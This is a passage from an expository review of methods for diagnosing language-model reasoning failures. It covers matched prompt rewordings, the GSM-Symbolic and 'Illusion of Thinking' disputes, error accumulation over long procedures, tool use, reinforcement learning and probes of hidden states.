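| Original version wrong | 17.4% | 12.6% |

Jiang and Zhai report that GPT-5-mini got both answers right in 54.6 per cent of pairs (which they call R), both wrong in 12.6 per cent (D) and exactly one right in 32.9 per cent (U). The model got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the rewritten version right in 314. Averaging accuracy separately for each version nearly cancels out these differences.

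Mean accuracy equals R + U/2, because a pair with one right answer counts as half right. For GPT-5-mini this gives 54.6 + 16.45, or about 71 per cent. The two separate accuracies don't determine R. If a model scores 70 per cent on the original versions and 72 per cent on the rewritten ones, R could be anywhere from 42 to 70 per cent. It would be 42 if the model never got both versions wrong, and 70 if it got the rewritten version right whenever it got the original right.

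The share of pairs with matching answers, R + D, is called invariance. It can be high for a bad reason, since a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly invariant. Even a model that picks "yes" at random 90 per cent of the time will agree with itself on 82 per cent of pairs, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Jiang and Zhai correct for this with

κ = (invariance − e) / (1 − e), where e = q² + (1 − q)²

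and q is the share of "yes" answers. A value of 0 means no more agreement than this kind of guessing would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 57.3 per cent of pairs, but its average κ was 0.00.

Errica and colleagues proposed two measures to supplement accuracy. Sensitivity tracks how much a model's predictions change when the prompt changes, and can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Consistency compares predictions for items of the same class. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that these measures revealed weaknesses that accuracy did not.

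Some of the disagreement between versions comes from chance, because the models in Jiang and Zhai's test chose their answers partly at random and could answer the same prompt "yes" once and "no" the next time. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the original prompts again, it repeated its answer 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with an invariance of 67.1 per cent, so much of its instability would probably have appeared without any rewriting. GPT-4.1 repeated its answer 96.4 per cent of the time but had an invariance of 87.9 per cent, so the rewriting probably explains most of its changes. The comparison is only approximate, because a rewritten problem may also make a model less certain.

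Jiang and Zhai also separated the effects of order and phrasing. Shuffling the sentences barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Rewriting all of them with the opposite phrase lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. Whether this counts as a surface failure depends on how we define the ability. If ordering people includes knowing that "Mia is behind Ivo" and "Ivo is in front of Mia" mean the same thing, the errors are failures of that ability.

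Failures were more common on longer problems. GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97.0 per cent of pairs with four names, but in 56.8 per cent with 1,024 names, although its mean accuracy there was still 73.1 per cent.

### From front and behind to left and right

Changing the vocabulary had a larger effect. Jiang and Zhai kept the underlying orders but replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4 to 86.2 per cent, so the new words did not make the problems harder for every model.

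GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the left/right problems, although "yes" was correct for only half. Combined with its overall accuracy, this implies that it got about 99 per cent of the "yes" problems right but only about 43 per cent of the "no" problems. A bias towards "yes" would produce this gap, whereas a general inability to order people would not. The bias may hide a correct answer that the model worked out internally. It also varied with the phrasing, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 83.8 per cent when the problems mixed "left" and "right".

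Invented words gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-27B was 87 per cent accurate on problems that described one person as "more zorbic than" another. But all the tested models did badly with the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", even though the prompt defined them as opposites.

### More reasoning, more tokens and more training

Reasoning before answering removed most of the failures on the front/behind problems. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. With no reasoning, it was right on 77.1 per cent of the originals and 82.6 per cent of the rewritten versions. With low effort, both figures were about 97, and with high effort they were 99.9 and 99.4. Most of the failures without reasoning therefore do not show a general inability to solve the problems.

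Results were worse in a separate test with 2,048 names. At high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94.0 per cent of the originals right but only 65.0 per cent of the rewritten versions. No reply reached the length limit, so cut-off replies do not explain the errors. But Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they selected the sentences to rewrite, so the result does not show that the extra names caused the drop.

Limits on reply length did matter for other models. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B was right almost every time it finished. Counting the problems it did not finish, its accuracy was 87.0 per cent on the originals and 79.1 per cent on the rewritten versions. Gemma-4-31B had only 20 tokens for its answer. On problems with 128 names, it started writing out its reasoning instead of giving an answer for 29 per cent of the originals and 84 per cent of the rewritten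 versions. When it gave a readable answer at this size, it was nearly always right. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The rewording made Gemma much more likely to break the answer format, which would look like poor reasoning in a plain accuracy score.

Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on other kinds of ordering problem and then tested it on front and behind. Training on examples with correct answers made the model perfect on the relations it had practised but hardly improved its results on front and behind. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and the training favours the correct ones, raised its accuracy on the original front/behind problems from 55.6 to 81.2 per cent. Invariance rose from 57.3 to 73.3, but on the longest problems the model's answers to the two versions still agreed less often than random guesses would.

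The reinforcement learning also raised how often the model agreed with itself when it was given the same prompt twice, from 64.8 to 93.7 per cent. The gap between this figure and invariance grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points, so the model's answers now depended more clearly on which version it received. The training methods used different data and amounts of training, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

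### GSM-Symbolic and the objections to it

An earlier study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), drew much broader conclusions from changes to familiar problems. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. They then tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview.

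Accuracy varied between sets of variants by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the new ones, perhaps because the originals had appeared in their training data. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers.

Adding irrelevant information caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 per cent on such problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their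 training data.

The variants with new numbers are not matched versions, because they have different correct answers and may require harder arithmetic. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the numbers in the new questions were generally larger. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others and treats the variants of one question as related. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy, and in four of those the change was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers.

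Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to find out what had gone wrong. The drop for phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a small program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests a problem with arithmetic. For gemma-2b, it disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities and the goal under headings, perhaps because this made it easier to track what each number referred to. Llama-3-8B gave many empty answers when the format was new. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than learned patterns. They acknowledge that these diagnoses are guesses from behaviour.

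The reanalysis weakens the claim that all these models share one defect, but it does not show that the other 12 were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. In the original study, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions, but this is weaker evidence of a common problem than it seems, because all the models answered the same questions. If the originals happened to be slightly easier, most models would show a drop for that reason alone.

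Długosz and colleagues did not test the problems with irrelevant information. Those problems are closer to matched versions, because the extra remark leaves the correct answer unchanged. However, people usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader could take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to exclude them. Subtracting them is still a mistake, but it may come from misunderstanding what is being asked.

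### Is sensitivity to wording itself a deficit?

The tests so far change the wording to uncover other causes of failure. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats sensitivity to wording as a reasoning failure in itself. The answer to a factual question depends on what the question means, so a model that gives different answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" is responding at least partly to the wording. Cox and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples too closely and misses the general rule.

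Cox and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the wording. Suppose we ask a question in two ways and collect six answers to each. The total variation in the answers is the average variation within each wording plus the variation between the averages for the two wordings. The prompt sensitivity ratio is the second part divided by the total. It will not be zero even if the wording has no effect, because averages of six random answers differ by chance. For six answers per wording, Cox and colleagues use a baseline of 1/6, or 16.7 per cent.

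On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ratio was 34.0 per cent for the base version of Llama 2 and 38.0 per cent for the chat version, which was trained further on human preferences. The further training seems to have increased sensitivity to wording here, although Chan and colleagues have good reasons to prefer models with instruction training. Both versions date from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer models.

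Asking a question in several ways also made it easier to tell when to trust the answer. Cox and colleagues used the variation among six answers from GPT-3.5 to predict whether it was right. The AUC was 0.79 when all six answers came from one wording and 0.85 when each came from a different wording. Varying the wording did not lower the model's accuracy. A model can therefore seem confident when asked the same wording repeatedly, even though its answers would vary if the wording changed.

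The argument is persuasive for factual questions. A model whose answer changes with an equivalent wording has not applied its knowledge reliably. But it may still have that knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf define competence by success under ideal conditions, which a failure in one wording does not rule out. Jiang and Zhai use a stricter standard, under which a competent model must answer every version of every problem in a family correctly. A model that can put people in order may still fall short of this standard because of an auxiliary factor, such as a bias towards "yes".

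Similar wordings may also suggest different things, as "thinks" and "knows" do in the earlier sentence about Alex and Bo. In opinion surveys, a slight change in wording may suggest what kind of answer the questioner expects. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares factual questions with questions about beliefs and reports that sensitivity to wording depends on the model, the dataset, the type of question and the kind of change. No single score can therefore describe a model's general sensitivity to wording.

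### What the answers leave open

Even carefully matched versions may let a model succeed without the intended reasoning. Jiang and Zhai always ask about the two people at the ends of the line, each of whom appears in only one of the sentences that describe the order. In the short example, Ivo appears only in "Ivo is in front of Mia", so a model that has learned to expect questions about the ends can answer "yes" without reading about Raj or Tess. The same shortcut works with 1,024 names. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model linked all the comparisons. A model that is able to link them might still answer wrongly because it failed to find the relevant sentence or misread "behind".

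An earlier version of the test contained another shortcut. Each prompt began with a list of everyone's names, which happened to be in the same order as the line. After training on such problems, Qwen3.5-9B was more than 99 per cent accurate on both the original and rewritten versions. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62.3 and 66.1 per cent. Matched versions can expose a shortcut only if they change the feature the model relies on, and both versions had kept the list in order.

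More behavioural tests can rule out further explanations, as the shuffled list did, but some explanations predict the same answers. When GPT-4.1 wrongly answers "yes" to a left/right problem, it may have failed to work out the order and fallen back on a default. Or it may have worked out the order correctly, but its bias towards "yes" outweighed the result. Either way, the output and the R, D and U shares would be the same.

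## Tests that add examples, thinking time or tools

Researchers can also test an explanation for a failure by removing the suspected obstacle. They might add worked examples to the prompt, allow the model more time to think or let it run code. If the failure disappears, the obstacle was part of the cause, unless the change also supplied an ability the model lacked. A student who divides correctly only with a calculator may know the method but make slips by hand, or she may not know how to divide at all.

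Several controls help distinguish these cases. Researchers can replace the remedy with useless text of the same length to check whether its content matters. They can test the suspected obstacle separately, for example by asking a model only to count. They can also choose a remedy that contains no information about the problem, such as extra thinking time, so that the solution has to come from the model itself.

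### Three early cases

Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen. A few examples could hardly teach a model English grammar, so they probably showed it what the task required.

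The dispute between Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell is harder to settle. Webb's group blamed the failures on counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which models could do if they ran code. But a program might do more than count. Numbering the letters in the prompt would be a narrower remedy, because it would leave the model to find the rule. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at the mechanism as well. A counting failure is an auxiliary factor if the model solves ordinary analogies using parts that do no counting, but it is evidence against the ability itself if it arises in the parts that normally produce the model's successes.

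The recurrent model that solved the sentence about glow sticks and mason jars is the clearest of the three cases. Repeating its internal computation added no examples or hints, so its weights already held the information required to solve it.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers, all at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

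- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as an intermediate stop. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding into the empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
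- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

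On small puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. These models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the point of collapse, even though they were well under their token limit.

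Shojaee and colleagues gave models the solution method in the prompt, but this did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The result was surprising because following a method should be easier than finding one. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities that hold up beyond a certain complexity.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the failures came mainly from the experiment's design. One objection, that the scoring counted unsolvable puzzles as failures, was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that most of the models they tested failed even with three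 pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers, or stopped early to avoid them. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while a 13-disk solution does not. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Stopping early can explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start of the list.

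Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right, although Lawsen acknowledges that there were few trials. The result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could have worked it out, because such programs are standard textbook examples and probably appear in the training data.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and then gave it the resulting position. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

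Results on River Crossing changed greatly when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, so a puzzle with a long solution is not always hard. Gemini had serious trouble only with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

### Following a known method for a long time

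A sudden collapse can also come from a small, steady rate of error, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets every move right with a probability of 99 per cent and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the same idea. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. At an overall success rate of 50 per cent, a model that is 99 per cent accurate per step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9 per cent accurate can complete about 693.

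Sinha and colleagues argue that the puzzle results show failures of execution, in which the models had the plan but could not carry it out for long enough. To test execution alone, they gave models a list of words with a number for each. They then gave the models one word at a time, and the models had to keep a running total of the numbers. Qwen3-32B, answering without thinking, was almost always right on the first word, but within 15 words its total was wrong more than half the time.

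The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes earlier in the conversation, models working without thinking made more mistakes later. Thinking removed this effect and let models complete many more steps. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single reply, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100 with thinking and GPT-5 over 2,100.

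These results explain why supplying the method did not help in the Apple experiments, since having a plan does not prevent errors in carrying it out. But a constant rate of random slips does not explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10 disks. DeepSeek-R1 also still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues made it always choose the most probable token, which removes random variation.

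*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a Tower of Hanoi test in which the disk labels were shuffled and the prompt included the method. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, so recall of a memorised solution does not explain the pattern either.

Dividing the work into single moves helps a great deal. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate model call for each move, took votes among several answers and discarded suspicious replies. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The model could evidently apply the rule to one position at a time, but software divided up the task and corrected errors, so the success can't be credited to the model alone.

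Checker Jumping was harder to divide into steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most positions caused almost no errors, but on a few, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes in most of its attempts. Different models also had trouble with different positions, so the puzzle alone did not determine where they failed.

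Pushkin and Abbé then had the models continue for eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and compared the results. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers per colour, and 80 per cent of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The method supplied none of the correct moves, so GPT-5.2 was already able to find them. It ran at a low reasoning setting and is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so its failures with simpler methods do not establish a limit for current models.

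### Letting a model run code

Later models can still fail on long computations that they have to write out. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort on a puzzle about a hidden formula. The formula combines many small terms, each depending on three inputs. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and has to identify which of 220 possible sets of three inputs the next term uses. It has to cancel the effect of the known terms in the examples, so the work grows with the number of terms.

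| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues ran a control experiment with two small Qwen3 models. After a model had solved a step with a program, they kept the program in the conversation but did not let the model run code on the next step. Accuracy stayed below 1 per cent, even when the model could revise its answer three times, so seeing a working program did not help these models unless they could run it.

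Whether code removed an obstacle or supplied the missing ability depends on which deficit is being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 wrote the programs themselves, so they could work out a method. The computer then carried out thousands of small operations, which the models could not do reliably in text. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models have trouble carrying out long procedures without tools, but not that they are generally unable to reason about the problem.

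### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers train reasoning models partly with reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about whether this adds reasoning ability or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

Researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises p to 60 per cent makes a single attempt much more likely to succeed but hardly changes pass@256.

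According to Shojaee and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that models with and without reasoning training reached about the same pass@k when they had enough attempts. This suggests that the training made existing solutions easier to sample. Shojaee and colleagues saw the same pattern on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when they gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens. But the models with reasoning training did better on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and their lead was larger on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one.

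The newer problems may have been harder and required abilities that only the thinking models had, or the older problems may have appeared in the training data and helped the non-thinking models. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, so the newer problems were probably not harder. The thinking models also had an advantage on medium-sized puzzles, where lucky guesses matter little because the answer is a long list of moves.

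None of this isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model with and without thinking, so comparing the two modes mainly measures the value of a long chain of thought. One long attempt can also solve problems that many short attempts cannot, because each step can build on earlier ones.

More recent evidence is also mixed. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, reinforcement learning on other ordering problems improved Qwen3.5-9B's performance on front/behind problems it had not been trained on, which suggests that it learned something general. But the model also became much more likely to repeat its own answers, as we would expect if training mainly strengthened existing tendencies. Pass@k can't be used to distinguish between these explanations here, because random guessing will eventually produce the right answer to a yes/no question.

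Koplow and colleagues cite reported solutions to open problems as a sign that reasoning models have some capacity to go beyond their training data. Their example is a manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI released in September 2026. A model cannot recall a solution that nobody had found before. But these results do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with the earlier training on text or the computation spent on the search.

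A better test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers are hard to guess and with equally long chains of thought. Even then, it is difficult to show that the original model could never find a solution, because after 1,000 failed attempts its true success rate could still be about 0.3 per cent.

### Correct working, wrong answer

More thinking does not help if a model reasons correctly and then reports the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models logic problems that chained up to ten operations and used invented operators. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only when A is true and B is false.

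Claude Sonnet 4 gave the wrong answer to 31 of 450 seven-operation problems. In all 31, every step of its written reasoning was correct, but the final answer was not. When Rao and colleagues showed the reasoning to Claude in a new conversation and asked for the value at the last step, it gave the correct value every time.

In a separate run, Claude made 34 errors on 300 problems, each time working out "true" and then answering "false". Telling it to look up every step in a table of the operator's values removed all the errors. Claude had already done the logic correctly without these instructions, so they did not supply a missing ability.

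The same instructions helped GPT-4o for a different reason. On problems with two operations, it often answered in a few tokens without working through the steps, and it was right only 36 per cent of the time for one operator. The instructions raised its accuracy on this operator by 62 points in a paired test, because they made it carry out the steps it had skipped. A reply limit of 256 tokens cut off the models' reasoning and lowered some scores by 30 to 54 points.

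Some newer models also contradict their own calculations. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which were physically impossible. One kind described a steel beam under a load greater than it could bear. The models had to calculate four quantities and mark the problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

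Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beam problems but rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones. When the researchers asked for the maximum load separately, its answers were accurate enough to reveal the large violations. In 27 replies across the main test, Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 stated that the design exceeded its limit, or gave a limit below the specified load or speed, and still reported "solved".

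The format may have contributed, because three of the four quantities had valid values even for an impossible beam. The original wording also omitted an assumption about the beam's support. Yang and Wang then added it, but Opus 5 still accepted 16 of the 20 impossible beams, and in 13 of these replies it wrote that the load was too high.

Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 a new set of designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible. It rejected every impossible design and accepted every possible one, so its failures on the full problems do not show that it could not judge feasibility. Two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original test, which required full answers.

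### Two abilities in planning

A remedy may improve one ability and leave another unchanged. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such differences in ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with eight kinds of planning question and 130 of each. Some ask what a single action would change, or where a plan first goes wrong. Others ask whether something could ever happen, or what must happen in every successful plan.

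Huang and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, wrote a chain of thought, or kept notes in files while they searched for a solution. The researchers analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions. They treated each combination of a model and a way of answering as a separate test-taker.

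The model that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities and a non-compensatory formula, which means that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the test-taker's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties on each ability. Suppose both difficulties are 0 and the test-taker's abilities are 3 and −1. The two factors are then 0.95 and 0.27, so the chance of a correct answer is about 26 per cent. Doubling the stronger ability to 6 raises that chance only to 27 per cent, while raising the weaker ability from −1 to 1 increases it to 70 per cent. Under a compensatory formula that adds the abilities, σ(θ₁ + θ₂), the original test-taker would have an 88 per cent chance.

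Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible and what it changes, from structural enumeration, which covers what can or must happen across all possible sequences of actions. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning, and chain of thought also improved it. In a regression, the coefficient for model size was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. The coefficients for chain of thought were 1.81 and −0.39, respectively.

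The evidence for exactly two abilities is suggestive but limited. The chosen formula predicted 86.1 per cent of held-out results correctly, compared with 84.7 per cent for one with a single ability. The benchmark's division into question types may also have shaped the result. Nearly every model scored close to zero on the hardest structural questions, so small improvements are difficult to detect. Larger proprietary models might behave differently.

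Huang and colleagues investigated where structural reasoning fails by doing part of it for the model. On questions about whether something could ever happen, Qwen3.5-27B was right 56.9 per cent of the time with a chain of thought, and 70.0 per cent when it was also given a complete list of the facts that could become true. Useless text of the same length made no difference, and false lists lowered accuracy by about 23 points, so the model was using the content. The complete list therefore made up for some of the reasoning ability the model lacked.

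The benefit was uneven. Complete lists did not help Qwen answer questions about what every successful plan must include. When Qwen had to name an action that could never become possible, they raised its accuracy only from 6.9 to 10.0 per cent.

Letting Qwen write a program to search the possibilities lowered its accuracy on the first kind of question to 35.4 per cent, mostly because Qwen translated the problem into code incorrectly. When the program searched correctly, Qwen always gave the right answer. Using code had corrected GPT-5.6 Sol's and Opus 4.8's failures on the hidden formulas, but a tool helps only if the model can describe the problem to it correctly.

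Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of the Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own verdicts. Both were wrong in 18.0 per cent of samples. In another 32.0 per cent, the probe was right and the model's output was wrong, which may mean that the models often had the right answer internally but failed to express it.

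The probes were right 66 per cent of the time and the outputs 50 per cent. If the two were unrelated, we would expect the probe to be right and the output wrong in 33 per cent of samples (0.66 × 0.50), and both to be wrong in 17 per cent. The observed figures are almost exactly the same. The relationship could be stronger within particular tasks, but these averages do not show that a correct probe reveals what the model was about to answer.

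Giving the model complete lists corrected 12.2 per cent of the errors where a probe had found the right answer in the hidden states and 14.3 per cent of those where the probe had been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is another reason for caution, because we might expect the model to need less help when the probe had found the right answer.

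## Reading the right answer from a model's internal states

A model that works out the right answer but reports the wrong one may leave traces of the right answer in its hidden states. Huang and colleagues found no clear evidence of this with their planning probes, but other researchers argue that language models "know more than they show".

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens that stated the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On general-knowledge questions, a probe separated one Mistral model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The researchers then sampled 30 answers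 to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge of a question if some internal score ranks the answers better than every external score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use hidden states. To measure how well a score ranks the answers, the paper pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one and counts how often the score ranks the correct answer higher.

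One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones were compared in eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs. Scores from asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and a probe of its internal states did so in all eight. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe did 40 per cent better on average than the best score based on the model's outputs, with an advantage of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In about 7 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

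However, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions but did not train the external scores this way. They also tried only three external scores, although their definition covers all possible ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from how they set up the comparison.

### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for the point at which a model loses the right answer. Each question gives premises and a conclusion and asks whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. The questions use 30 logical structures in each of 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 problems. Each problem appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". In one software problem, the false conclusion swaps "application" and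 "module", so both versions contain the same words.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid, so it got exactly half of them right. But it tended to favor YES over NO by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. This margin separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, and a linear probe on the hidden states of layer 18 reached 0.964.

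The probes' AUC also rose through the layers, from at most 0.60 in the first few to about 0.95 by layer 16, where it levelled off. This suggests that the model computes something about the conclusion, because a giveaway word would probably be readable in the first few layers.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers reveal nothing about which conclusions are valid:

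- A misplaced threshold. The margin ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones, but nearly all the margins fall on the same side of zero, so the model always gives the same answer.
- A verdict that the output direction misses. A probe can recover the verdict from the hidden states, but the margin does not rank the conclusions.
- No detectable verdict. Neither the margin nor a probe separates valid conclusions from invalid ones.

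Suppose a model with a misplaced threshold gives four valid conclusions margins of 5.1, 4.6, 4.2 and 3.4, and four invalid ones margins of 3.8, 2.9, 2.4 and 1.7. Every margin is positive, so the model answers YES all eight times and is right four times. Yet the valid conclusion has the larger margin in 15 of the 16 pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, which is an AUC of 0.94. Raising the threshold for YES from 0 to 3.1 makes seven of the eight answers right. The only error is the invalid conclusion with a margin of 3.8.

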